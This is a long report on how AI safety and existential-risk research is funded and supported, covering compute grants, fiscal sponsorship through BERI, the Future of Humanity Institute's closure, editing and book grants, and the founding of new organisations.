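Some safety research also helps developers build more capable AI, so free compute could add to the danger it is meant to reduce. For example, Silverstein and Ganguli want to make training more predictable, which could help developers steer models towards safer behaviour. But they will also test whether a change to the design of language models speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful to any AI company.

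Allen and Taufer point out that academics have often responded to a lack of compute by developing ideas that others later use at a larger scale. For example, a method for training models cheaply on four GPUs could be worth a great deal to a company with 100,000. This weakens the objection that academic labs are too small to matter because even Steinhardt's grant would rent only a few dozen GPUs and companies would probably make most of the same discoveries themselves.

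Funders mostly deal with this by restricting the subjects they support. The Future of Life Institute does not count work as safety research if it makes AI systems generally more competent, unless it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The Center for AI Safety approves projects in advance. Both checks depend on the researcher's plan, and neither can prevent an unexpected result from being useful to developers. A student funded in cash can also change direction without telling anyone.

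Using compute to test whether a probe can catch an existing model lying is probably less likely to speed up AI development than using it to invent a faster way to train new models. A cautious funder could give most of its compute to research on existing models, but it would then turn down projects like Silverstein and Ganguli's, whose safety benefits depend on changing how developers train AI.

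## Administrative support and fiscal sponsorship

A researcher may have a stipend, enough GPUs and a contractor ready to label data, but still have no way to pay the contractor. A grant to a university research group legally goes to the university, so the group must follow the university's spending rules and wait for its offices to process payments.

### Why a university group may not be able to spend its grant

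Hiring usually takes longest. A university normally advertises the post, has a panel choose among the applicants and sets the salary on a fixed scale, which may pay far less than a good software engineer can earn elsewhere. If a two-year grant includes an engineer's salary and the appointment takes nine months, the group loses more than a third of the engineer's time and may need the funder's permission to use the leftover money later.

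Even small purchases and hires can each take up days of a researcher's time. A lab may want a monthly software subscription, equipment from a supplier its university doesn't use, or a research assistant for one month, starting in two days. Hiring a contractor in another country may raise tax and sanctions questions that the department's administrator has never dealt with.

Universities also charge overhead, a percentage on top of a project's direct costs that helps pay for buildings, libraries and administrators. If the rate is r, a grant of T leaves

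T ÷ (1 + r)

for the research itself. At an assumed rate of 50%, a $300,000 grant pays for $200,000 of research.

Many of the rules exist for good reasons. When Bogdanoski was preparing a proposal from Berkeley to the FTX Foundation, the university's research administrators first wanted to know the foundation's full name, address and charitable status in the Bahamas. FTX's bankruptcy shows why a university should ask who is giving it money, although proof of charitable status would not have revealed that the donor was about to collapse.

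### The Future of Humanity Institute

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had more money than it could spend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, and its research helped to establish existential risk as an academic subject. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), much of this grant remained unspent because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later stopped the institute from hiring at all.

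After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it into the institute's account. They jokingly called this amount of effort "the Oxford". Appointing senior people from other disciplines was nearly impossible, and the rules also excluded candidates without a conventional academic background.

Some of the delays affected urgent work. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 during the first wave. He wanted to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world and had an offer of philanthropic money. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the expansion never happened because the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

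In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020. The faculty negotiated occasional exceptions, but the institute, which once had about 40 staff, was back to its 2017 size by June 2022. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Oxford has said little about its reasons. It told Ough that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided on closure "after such consideration". In an earlier statement, which a reader quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom said the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

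The university had also suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 while it investigated an offensive email about race that he had written in 1996 and his apology for it. It concluded that he did not hold racist views. According to Bostrom, it also told him that the affair had nothing to do with the closure. The affair can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public.

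Most of the evidence about the faculty's behaviour comes from people who worked at the institute, and the faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough. But some of them also blamed the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff travelled without risk assessments and left the faculty paying monthly charges for a visitor's SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, wrote in his 2021 resignation letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg agreed that the institute had neglected those relations.

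The Future of Humanity Institute had also become larger than the philosophy faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The Global Priorities Institute, whose research looked more like ordinary academic work, was still operating in the same faculty after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. So an institute could survive under the faculty's rules, though they probably suited a small group of philosophers much better than a fast-growing institute that wanted to hire engineers.

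The institute's AI governance team, its largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Other staff discussed leaving, or moving to an Oxford college or the physics faculty, but they valued their connection with the university. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

### How BERI began

A group can stay in its university and ask an outside charity to do some of its hiring and buying. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, created the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017 to do this. The manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who approved its small first grant expected BERI to act faster than a university and to help several organisations at once. He knew Critch and planned to check a year or two later how useful BERI had been.

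Later that year, BERI asked Open Philanthropy for $403,890 to cover the next year and a half. Of this, $162,490 was for core staff and $241,400 for contractors who would work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Another $245,810 would have bought more of the contractors' time. At the time, BERI had about $50,000, including a $5,000 loan. Its executive director was an unpaid volunteer with a full-time research job, who wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI.

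BERI wanted a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a writer for its own office. The contractors would include a machine learning engineer, a Python developer, an event coordinator, a typesetter, an illustrator and a generalist for tasks such as finding ergonomic desks. BERI pointed out that some of this work does little for a young academic, who needs to publish papers, but helps the CV of an engineer who wants to work in industry.

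BERI planned to try people out on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them larger ones, and it budgeted for several trials per role. The Future of Humanity Institute's trials were much longer because dismissing someone at Oxford was practically impossible. It hired researchers for two or three years, then extended the contracts of perhaps 30% of them. A lab using BERI could replace an unsuitable engineer after about two months instead of waiting years for a contract to end.

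### From a researcher's request to a contractor's payment

BERI's first jobs were small. The Center for Human-Compatible AI was holding its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent the centre a web developer. Smitha Milli, an incoming PhD student, had been maintaining the centre's website herself. She could now email requests to the developer, who usually made the changes the same day and needed almost no supervision.

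A larger request takes a few more steps. Suppose Ines works in a lab that BERI supports and needs someone to check several thousand labels over six weeks. She sends her contact at BERI a description of the job, a budget and a starting date. BERI checks that the work serves its charitable purpose and that money is available. In 2017 its executive director also considered whether the lab could easily get the same help elsewhere.

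If BERI agrees, it finds a contractor or uses one Ines suggests, and signs the contract in its own name. The contractor labels a small first batch, which Ines checks. If the labels are poor, BERI can end the arrangement and try someone else. Otherwise the contractor finishes the job and sends BERI an invoice, Ines confirms the work is complete, and BERI pays. Ines has to define the task and judge the result, but the university doesn't have to hire or pay anybody.

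This works best when donors give money to BERI for a particular group, because money already in a university's account is hard to get out. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists an $881,000 gift from Founders Pledge in 2023 for BERI's work with two Berkeley centres and for a training programme in London. Some funders split a project between BERI and the university. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks 2024* describes a $713,000 grant to BERI for work on managing risks from AI, and a separate grant to Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity for related work.

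### Engineers for university labs

Engineers are the most expensive help BERI provides. Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant for BERI to hire machine learning engineers for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, after professors and students there suggested that more engineering support would speed up their research. Engineers can turn a theoretical method into working software, reproduce other groups' results and clean up code so that outsiders can use it. PhD students can do this work too, but may do it slowly and get little credit.

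In November 2021, BERI advertised for a full-time engineer to work with a lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst on a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms. These algorithms let users specify limits on a system's behaviour and are designed to keep to those limits with high probability. BERI had funding for at least a year and thought that would be long enough to write the main parts of the library. Software needs maintenance after the engineer leaves, so a one-year post can leave a lab with a program that nobody there knows how to repair.

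### From odd jobs to sponsored projects

By May 2020, BERI had provided over $1 million of support to groups at Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. It then opened its free services to more university groups and to individual researchers. The total had passed $6 million by July 2023, when elizabethcooper and sawyer (2023) invited another round of applications in *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*. The services included equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and experts to help with research.

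In January 2024, BERI was working with 37 university groups and had two full-time core staff. Two people can support that many groups only if most ask for help infrequently or contractors do most of the work. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to take on more groups that year.

BERI had also become the legal home of whole projects. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI sponsored the training programme until 2024, when MATS became an independent charity. Cause IQ, which compiles American charities' tax filings, lists the MATS programme's director among BERI's paid staff for 2023, with earnings of $137,700, slightly more than the person who had been running BERI.

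On an older version of its home page, BERI called university groups its primary focus. By 2026, it gave fiscally sponsored projects equal prominence and offered them financial management, human resources, grant administration and legal compliance. BERI says on the page that it has spent over $33 million on its programmes since 2017 and worked with more than 550 people. It puts the number of groups and projects supported at more than 150 in one place and more than 115 in another. The earlier $6 million figure covered only university groups, so it is not comparable with the $33 million.

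### What BERI's users reported

In January 2022, BERI asked 58 people at its 14 university collaborations how much difference its help had made, and 28 replied anonymously. On average, respondents said that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54% would have been slower or taken more of their own time. BERI apparently made little difference to the remaining 11% or so.

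Of the 23 people who answered a question about whether BERI had ever made their projects slower or harder, 22 said it never had, and one said it had done so for 20% of projects. In the comments, one person doubted that an organisation they had set up would have existed without BERI. Another found its advice good only about 90% of the time.

These answers are estimates of what would have happened without the service, which nobody observed. A researcher who thinks a project would have failed may underestimate how hard they would have looked for another solution. Respondents also had reason to want the free service to continue, though anonymity made flattery less useful. The "slower" category includes both a day's delay and a year's.

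More than half of those invited did not reply, and people who remember a service fondly may be more willing to fill in a form about it. Suppose each of the 30 who didn't reply would have answered 0% to the first question. The average for all 58 would then have been

(28 × 35% + 30 × 0%) ÷ 58 ≈ 17%

If all the missing answers had been 100%, the average would have been about 69%. Neither extreme is likely, but these answers could easily have moved the average by ten percentage points. BERI also invited mostly people it had recently helped, so the survey provides little information about people whose requests BERI refused or who had stopped asking.

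The averages give each respondent equal weight, however many projects they had. For example, if one professor had 20 projects and would have lost 10% of them without BERI, while another had two and would have lost 90%, the average would be 50%, but BERI would have saved only about 3.8 of the 22 projects, or 17%. BERI acknowledged this problem in a footnote. Weighting the answers by number of projects would not entirely solve it, because a software subscription would still count as much as a year of an engineer's work.

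The survey is reasonable evidence that BERI saved its users trouble, but its figures are too uncertain to show how much extra research a donor's money bought. In 2017 BERI planned to record every request, why it accepted or refused it, and the hours its contractors worked, and to share these records privately with funders. Those records could allow a better estimate, especially if someone followed up on the requests that BERI refused.

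### How fiscal sponsorship works

Under fiscal sponsorship, an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. The project's leader and the sponsor first sign an agreement about the sponsor's fee, the leader's authority over the budget and what happens if the project leaves the sponsor. Donors then give to the sponsor, which records the money separately for the project, takes its fee and pays the project's bills. In the United States, donors can deduct these gifts from their taxable income because the sponsor is already a charity.

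The legal details depend mainly on whether the project becomes part of the sponsor, an arrangement American lawyers call Model A. In Model C, the project stays independent and the sponsor passes money to it as grants.

| | Model A, inside the sponsor | Model C, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff | The sponsor | The project |
| Who is liable for the project's activities | The sponsor | Mainly the project |
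| Who owns software, data and equipment | The sponsor, unless the agreement says otherwise | Usually the project |
| Educopia's fee for new projects | 15% of revenue | 10% of revenue |

The fees come from Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, which gives a general American sponsor's terms for projects joining after June 2026. They are high by the standard of NYLPI (2020), a legal guide for New York nonprofits, which put the usual maximum at 10% of donations, plus a possible set-up charge. Model A costs more because the sponsor does more and takes on more risk. But the Raft Foundation, another sponsor, warns that Model C grants generally count as taxable income for the project, which may be able to offset them with its expenses.

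At 15%, Ines would pay $120,000 a year and have $680,000 left. Since the fee is a share of the whole budget and university overhead is a percentage on top of direct costs, the two rates are not directly comparable. A fee of f takes the same share of a grant as an overhead rate of

f ÷ (1 − f)

so 15% is equivalent to overhead of about 17.6%. That is much less than the 50% in the earlier example, but the sponsor may not provide an office, a library or PhD students.

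As a project grows, a fiscal sponsor's percentage fee rises faster than the cost of the administrative work. If a project could run its own administration for $90,000 a year, a sponsor charging 15% would be cheaper only on budgets below $600,000, and one charging 10% only on budgets below $900,000. With a budget of $800,000, the project could save $30,000 a year by leaving the sponsor that charges 15%, but it would also have to find a board, obtain charitable status and take legal responsibility for its staff. A sponsor's existing board can supervise the money from the first day, as the Trust for Conservation Innovation (2014) points out in its guide for new projects.

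### Choosing among sponsors

NYLPI advises projects to look for a sponsor with a similar mission, experience of similar work, enough money and staff, and tested policies. BERI meets the first two criteria for most existential-risk projects. Rethink Priorities, which also sponsors other organisations, had about five full-time staff for sponsorship and new projects in 2023, out of about 71. It named Epoch and Apollo among the projects it was then supporting.

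General sponsors can suit a large project with ordinary needs. Educopia accepts projects with at least $150,000 in annual revenue. Ines's organisation could easily meet that minimum, but her first six-month stipend could not. Players Philanthropy Fund offers accounting, tax receipts and state registrations, and lets a project keep its own public identity, according to its *Benefits & Services of Fiscal Sponsorship*.

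The Raft Foundation accepts both kinds of project but manages its money on Open Collective, a platform that makes finances public. It hopes to offer a private option when it has more staff and money. Public accounts reassure donors but could be a serious problem for a biosecurity group that doesn't want to reveal which laboratory is testing its equipment.

The cheapest route for someone who needs only one grant may be through a funder. Lightcone Commons, for example, can provide a charitable home for a 3% platform fee. A low fee matters less to a project that also needs payroll, health insurance and someone to handle complaints about managers.

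### When a sponsor fails or disagrees

In Model A fiscal sponsorship, a project's money legally belongs to the sponsor, so the project can lose it because of another project's lawsuit or debt. Promises to use donations for a particular project give some protection, but staff may still wait months while lawyers work out who is entitled to the money.

FTX's collapse tested two fiscal sponsors, Effective Ventures and BERI. Effective Ventures, which housed several projects, told donors that its settlement with FTX's estate would not use money given to particular projects, except money that had come from FTX. BERI returned all the money it had received from FTX. Both sponsors survived, but one with smaller reserves or less generous backers might have had to close, leaving all its projects to find new sponsors at once.

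Sponsors that specialise in existential risk may also rely on the same donors as their projects. Tallinn alone had given BERI more than $7 million by July 2022. If he lost his fortune or lost interest in the field, a project could lose its funding just as its sponsor was cutting staff. A general sponsor would be safer in this respect, but might understand the research less well.

Liability can restrict what a sponsored project does. A sponsor that is legally responsible for every contract may refuse to let a researcher publish a dangerous security flaw, even if the researcher thinks publication would help. US lobbying limits apply to the whole charity, so one project's lobbying can use up another's allowance.

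Divided control can cause more ordinary problems. For example, an engineer employed by BERI may take instructions from a Berkeley professor. If the professor is happy with the work but BERI thinks the engineer has broken its code of conduct, BERI has to decide what to do, and the lab may lose its only engineer.

Under Model A, a sponsor has much the same power over a project as Oxford had over the Future of Humanity Institute. It can stop hiring, refuse a donation or end the arrangement. Ines therefore needs to settle, before she signs, whether she could take her staff, money, data and software to another charity. One respondent to BERI's survey no longer qualified for BERI's help after leaving an organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere.

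### Avoiding rules that exist for a reason

An outside charity can do harm if it helps researchers avoid a check that protects other people. Using the charity to buy a keyboard from a supplier the university hasn't approved is harmless. But if a researcher wants to pay people to talk to a model that tries to manipulate them, a university ethics committee might require her to warn participants, let them withdraw and delete their data. If she hired them through a sponsor to avoid that review, the experiment would start sooner, but participants might not get those protections.

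The same concern applies to work with dangerous pathogens, exports of sensitive technology and secret payments from companies. Some of the rules that annoyed staff at the Future of Humanity Institute belong in this group too. A travel risk assessment is tedious before a conference in Brussels, but useful before a visit to a country where the police detain foreign academics.

BERI's *Transparency* page publishes audited accounts and a conflict-of-interest policy, and lists an outside mediator who receives anonymous complaints. These measures protect donors and staff more than the subjects of an experiment. It would be sensible for the sponsor to handle contracts and purchases while the university keeps its ethics and safety reviews, including for work by contractors it does not pay.

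Gianna Kone, an administrator at Berkeley, welcomed BERI's help with the 2017 conference and thought an outside partner that knew the university's contacts and policies could fill gaps in the university's own service. Administrators will probably be less welcoming if they first hear of a contractor when something has gone wrong.

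## Writing, editing and publishing support

Once Ines's contractor has checked the labels and her experiment has worked, she still has to explain the result to people who could use it. An engineer at an AI company needs to know exactly how her monitor works, while a civil servant needs a few pages, without equations, on how far to trust it. Universities mostly reward the technical paper, so a young researcher who spends three months on a plain report, or three years on a book, may hurt her chances of getting a job. Few science degrees teach people to write for the public.

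### What unclear writing costs

In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund agreed to pay $100,000 to cover half of the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's stipend for two years. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, found her work very dense and couldn't find anyone to explain it to him simply. He relied mainly on other people's good opinion of her. A researcher with equally difficult work and fewer admirers might not have been funded.

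Formal writing can also make a result look stronger than it is. Habryka regretted the overly academic presentation of Alexander Turner's theorems about when AI systems seek power, because people kept reading too much into them. He had often seen this problem in papers written partly to make AI safety respectable. Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, supported Daniel Filan's podcast partly because she thought informal conversation could reveal a researcher's motives and confidence better than a paper.

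Grantmakers also struggle to find time to write. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues explained in *December 2021* that the fund's grant reports had become shorter because it was making more grants and its managers had limited time. Shorter reports give applicants less to learn from.

Paying an editor makes most sense when a document has many readers. Suppose an editor spends h hours on a paper at p dollars an hour, and the changes save each of N readers t hours, worth v dollars an hour. The editing pays for itself if

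N × t × v > h × p

If everyone's time is equally valuable, 10 hours of editing that saves each reader five minutes is worthwhile once a paper has more than 120 readers. A specialised paper may have fewer careful readers, but editing it may still be worthwhile because one of them may be deciding whether to fund the next experiment.

### From research assistance to publicity

Ines could pay for help at several stages. A research assistant would collect data or check sources before she wrote anything. Once she had a draft, a substantive editor would question her argument, move sections around and ask for missing evidence. A copy-editor would correct the grammar and make the terms consistent only after that, because money spent on copy-editing is wasted if she later has to rewrite half the paper. She might then need a typesetter, an illustrator, a translator or a publicist.

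Research assistance can be cheap. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $4,500 for 300 hours of help ($15 an hour) with a survey of 2,250 American bioethicists. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economics student, received $11,440 to hire freelancers to collect data on close referendums (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). Help from permanent staff costs more. One grant provided $84,000 for a year of executive and research assistance for two researchers.

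The path from funding to publication is unusually well documented for a $27,000 grant to Nick Wilson, a public health professor in New Zealand. He hired a research assistant for a study of islands that might survive a sunlight-blocking catastrophe, such as a nuclear winter. After finishing the study, the team posted a long summary and two preprints online and submitted articles to journals. The team found that some islands could probably feed their people, but a technological society might still struggle there if trade broke down.

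Some papers need support other than editing. One anonymous grantee received $26,000 for software engineering to revise and resubmit a paper on reinforcement learning, and another grant of $1,200 paid for 40 hours of work to finish a paper on governing AI through compute.

The best-documented plan for typesetting and illustration is BERI's from 2017. A typesetter would save researchers time formatting papers in LaTeX, a system scientists use to lay out equations, and fixing conflicts between LaTeX add-ons. An illustrator would draw clear graphics for papers and talks. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended the full amount BERI requested and mentioned research illustrators as possible hires. This shows that there was money for such a post, but not that BERI filled it.

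Some organisations use their own staff for writing and editing. Future Impact Group credits its co-founder Suryansh Mehta with contributing to and editing *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook he worked on with Dan Hendrycks at the Center for AI Safety. A contributor who also edits can correct the substance as well as the wording, but the effect of the editing alone is then hard to judge.

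Translation may also need a specialist, since the translator has to find equivalents for terms that English-speaking researchers invented only recently. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Jérémy Perret $24,800 for work in France that included text, audio, video and events. A local communicator like Perret has more freedom than a book's translator to choose examples that suit the audience.

### Who paid for the books

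Three well-known books have brought existential risk to general readers: Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The largest cost of a book is usually the author's time, and people with research jobs can often write during working hours. Russell is a professor at Berkeley, Ord worked at Oxford, and Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A writer without such a job needs a grant or a publisher's advance.

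The table lists grants for particular books. Open Philanthropy paid for publicity and free copies, while the Long-Term Future Fund mainly paid authors to write.

| Book | What the grant supported | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* | Promotion | $38,350 |
| *The Precipice* | Copies for a conference at Stanford | Up to $24,000 |
| *Human Compatible* | A publicity firm | $17,000 |
| Darren McKee's book on the threat from advanced AI | The book project | $50,000 |
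| Thomas Moynihan's book on the history of longtermism | Six months' salary | $27,819 |
| Timothy Underwood's novel based on the effective altruism community | Writing | $15,000 |
| Isabel Johnson's book on the dangers of a nuclear strike | Research, writing and publication | $5,000 |

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do now. Moynihan wanted to explain why it had become popular only recently. His grant supported him until money from another funder arrived, giving him time he might have lost to a slow decision.

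McKee, Underwood and Johnson received $70,000 between them, about 0.6% of what the Long-Term Future Fund paid out from January 2022 to April 2023. A project like Johnson's would be harder to fund now, because the successor fund at EA Funds usually makes larger grants and requires nuclear projects to have a link to AI.

### *The Precipice* after publication

Ord's book is the easiest of these to trace because several funders' records mention it. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Support for The Precipice* (2020) dates the $38,350 in funding to January 2020. Open Philanthropy recommended this as two grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hoped the book would teach people inside and outside the movement about longtermism. The book came out on 3 March, as Covid-19 was spreading, and Ord could not tour to promote it.

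Open Philanthropy later offered the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative up to $24,000 for copies of Ord's book to give to people at a conference. Good Ventures lists a grant of $9,931 for this, probably because the copies cost less than the limit. At an assumed $15 a copy, that would buy about 660 books. Some presumably went to people who already agreed with Ord, since the recipients had chosen to attend a conference on existential risks.

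A review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* called the book "engaging" and highlighted Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. The estimate also influenced funders' thinking. In 2021 Bergal guessed that Ord's forecasts of existential risk were the best available, but she wanted forecasts that outsiders would find more credible. The Long-Term Future Fund therefore gave $200,000 to a forecasting tournament run by the well-known prediction researcher Philip Tetlock and two colleagues. Another donor added $372,000.

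The book helped set the standard that a $572,000 project tried to improve on. This is good evidence that the book influenced one grantmaker, but she already worked in the field and would probably have read it without any publicity.

### Free editing for shorter pieces

Finding an editor for one short report can take longer than the editing. *It could be useful if someone ran a copyediting service* (2022) suggested that someone coordinate a pool of editors, preferably ones who knew the subject. In the previous year, a colleague of the post's author had heard from about ten people looking for copyeditors.

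Since 2021, LessWrong users with at least 100 karma (points earned from votes on their posts and comments) have been able to request free feedback from a professional editor by clicking a button below a draft to open a chat. Justis, who edits for the service, wrote in *PSA* (2025) that he tries to reply within about a day and will look at anything from typos to whether the argument makes sense. He also edits whole series of posts and sometimes considers opinion articles or formal papers. In four years, the service had only once had to ask someone to slow down.

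LessWrong pays for the editing. When the service began, the site's most recent funding had come from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures has since stopped supporting the site. In one month of 2022, Justis edited 32 posts and still had time for more. If each took three hours at $60 an hour, the month's editing would have cost about $5,800. With a central service, writers don't need to find and pay an editor, and the editor doesn't need to find customers.

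Some readers thought beginners needed editing help more than people who had earned the required 100 karma. The LessWrong team worried about getting too many requests from people who had put little work into their drafts, but it let newcomers ask for an exception to the requirement. *Editing Advice for LessWrong Users*, by an editor for the service, offers simple techniques writers can use themselves, because so many requests are for proofreading and clearer language.

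Editing services can depend on one person. In *Editing available for EA Forum drafts*, Aaron offered to read people's drafts as part of his job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. He said the service was in wide demand, but he stopped when he left in December 2021. Justis now also edits for EA Forum users with at least 200 karma, but he says people use the button there only occasionally. Demand for editing evidently varies a good deal, even between two websites that share many readers.

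### Paying people to explain other people's research

Researchers may not be good at explaining their work, so funders sometimes pay other people to do it. AI safety researchers call this distillation. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles $54,962 for additional fellows to write explanations for the website AISafety.info, and gave Jonas Hallgren $14,600 to set up a course teaching newcomers to distil theoretical papers. Liam Carroll received $8,000 for six weeks of blog posts to make singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how AI models learn, accessible to computer scientists.

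Other grants funded people to write for a wider audience. Nicholas Whitaker, a co-founder and editor of the magazine *Works in Progress*, received $18,000 for three months of blogging and community building. He planned to connect longtermists with people who study the causes of scientific and economic progress. Chris Patrick received $5,000 to write a guide to AI safety researchers and their recent work for interested laypeople.

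Journalists have separate sources of support, including Tarbell and BlueDot's media grants. A reporter can investigate a company's claims as well as explain them, but needs an editor who is free to publish an unwelcome story. Distillation is easier to commission because the funder can choose the paper and ask its author to check the result. A good distiller will sometimes find that the original argument doesn't work.

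### What AI writing tools have changed

AI has made basic editing cheap. A 10,000-word report contains roughly 13,000 tokens, so having a model read it would cost about 13 cents at $10 per million tokens. But the author still has to check the suggestions, and considering 100 changes at a minute each would take an hour and 40 minutes.

Edits need careful checking because a small change in wording can alter a scientific claim. A researcher might write that her monitor "caught most of the mistakes we planted", and an AI model might shorten this to "catches most mistakes". The shorter version is smoother but claims far more than her experiment showed.

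Justis regularly asks several AI models for feedback on his blog posts. In 2025 he found them poor at catching subtle inconsistencies and thought their attempts to clarify sentences often changed the meaning. They also almost always pushed the prose towards their own style. He admitted that people would expect an editor to prefer human editors, and advised people to try both. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so his complaint about inconsistencies may well be out of date.

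One LessWrong reader wanted an AI tool that would find errors in reasoning and add qualifications. Such a tool would compete with substantive editors, whose work is harder to replace than that of proofreaders. An editor who knows the field may realise that an argument won't persuade a particular official, or that another team has already tried the experiment. As proofreading gets cheaper, funders have more reason to spend their editing money on people with such knowledge.

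### Measuring what editing and publicity add

Sales figures reflect the author's reputation, the subject, the news and the publisher's own marketing. Suppose a book sells 50,000 copies after a $38,350 publicity campaign. If the campaign caused 5% of the sales, each extra copy cost about $15. If it caused 0.5%, each cost about $153. The sales total is the same in both cases, and some buyers may not read the book.

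Citations also don't show how much editing helped. An author may cite *The Precipice* for its one in six estimate, but could have cited it just as easily from a badly edited book. Influence can also spread without citations. Bergal found several reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI informative, and some of the centre's work had informed Luke Muehlhauser's thinking. But she guessed that most of the centre's impact came from training people, which a funder would miss by counting only its publications.

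Readers and writers can describe effects that statistics don't measure, though enthusiastic ones are more likely to comment. One LessWrong user said Justis had pointed out several of their bad habits, which would improve everything they wrote afterwards. Another got exactly the feedback they wanted and then didn't publish the draft. A count of published posts would understate the value of the first edit and leave out the second entirely.

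Acknowledgements are also incomplete. Justis lets authors decide whether to credit him, and most don't. Comparing posts that thank an editor with posts that don't would therefore count many edited posts as unedited.

Tetlock's tournament included a better way to measure the value of explanation. The organisers planned to recruit a representative national sample and ask for forecasts. They would then show half the participants predictions by people with excellent forecasting records, and show the other half the same predictions with the reasons for them. Everyone would revise their forecasts, and the organisers would compare the two groups' accuracy to measure what the reasons had added.

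A funder could test whether editing helps readers understand a report by randomly giving them either the original or the edited version, then asking both groups the same questions about it. Paying 200 readers $20 an hour for half an hour each would cost $2,000. The test couldn't predict whether a minister would act on the report.

### Funders and public argument

Bergal supported Moynihan's book because she thought books could help build a movement and bring longtermist ideas into the mainstream. This is a normal reason for a charity to pay for a book, but it means funders help decide which arguments the public hears. If the same few donors pay for authors' salaries, publicity and free copies, readers may not realize that several seemingly independent books share the same backers.

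The publicity grants came too late to change what the books said. Open Philanthropy paid the publicity firm Press Shop after *Human Compatible* had come out, and the money to promote *The Precipice* arrived two months before publication. But Open Philanthropy had supported Russell's research centre since 2016, and a funder with a long relationship with an author can have some influence over a manuscript without editing it.

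Grantmakers also sometimes fund people they disagree with. Habryka was unenthusiastic about the direction of Turner's research, yet considered the grants to Turner among the Long-Term Future Fund's best in recent years. Habryka particularly wanted to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong. But Turner shared Habryka's concern about AI, so this is weak evidence that the fund would have supported a book arguing that existential risk is exaggerated.

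A funder's reputation can also make a report less persuasive. The fund paid Solomon Sia to recommend changes to American rules on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Linchuan Zhang, who evaluated the grant, thought a connection with effective altruism had gone from a slight advantage in 2022 to a moderate liability in 2023. Sia and his collaborator still considered it an advantage. Authors who agree with Zhang may be tempted not to name their funders, which would make it harder for readers to tell which books and reports share a funder.

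## Starting new organisations: founders, training and workspace

A clear paper may persuade funders that AI companies need Ines's monitoring software, but somebody has to leave a job, hire engineers and run the organisation that builds it. If nobody will, the money goes unspent, however many grantmakers a funder employs. Ines may not be the right person. She knows how to test a monitor, but she has never set a salary, dismissed anyone or asked a company for access to its models.

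In an article encouraging people to become grantmakers, Hazell suggested that founding and expanding ambitious organisations was probably even more neglected than grantmaking. MATS reached a similar view after training ten cohorts of researchers. According to its *Founding and Field-Building*, which describes a track MATS opened in 2026, the field has more promising ideas than "general managers" to champion them, and funding is growing faster than the field's capacity to use it.

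### From a funder's idea to a working organisation

Funders rarely publish the whole history of an organisation they helped to create, so the steps below come from different cases.

Staff at Coefficient Giving worked with Heron AI Security to find gaps in information security. Together they drew up a shortlist of pressing problems, which Heron's new programmes address.

After identifying a gap, a grantmaker writes a short outline of what an organisation would do, whom it would hire first and what a year would cost. Too much detail would be wasted, because a good founder will want to change the plan. A BlueDot mentor on MATS's founding track expects fellows to spend one or two of the ten weeks deciding what to do and the rest doing it.

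Finding a founder is often the hardest part of starting an organisation. Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit and investment firm, specialises in this. It gives grants and advises accomplished leaders on changing careers. Mike McCormick, who founded Halcyon in 2023, says in *Halcyon Futures*, a page on the investor directory Founder Lodge, that Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million. That is an average of up to $15 million each, but a few investor-backed companies could account for most of the money.

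A new organisation's first funding may cover little more than a year. Jai Dhyani, a former engineer at Meta and Amazon, founded Luthien to turn research on AI control into a usable product. AI control aims to keep AI systems safe even if they try to cause harm. Within two months, Luthien had raised nearly $190,000 from a network of early donors.

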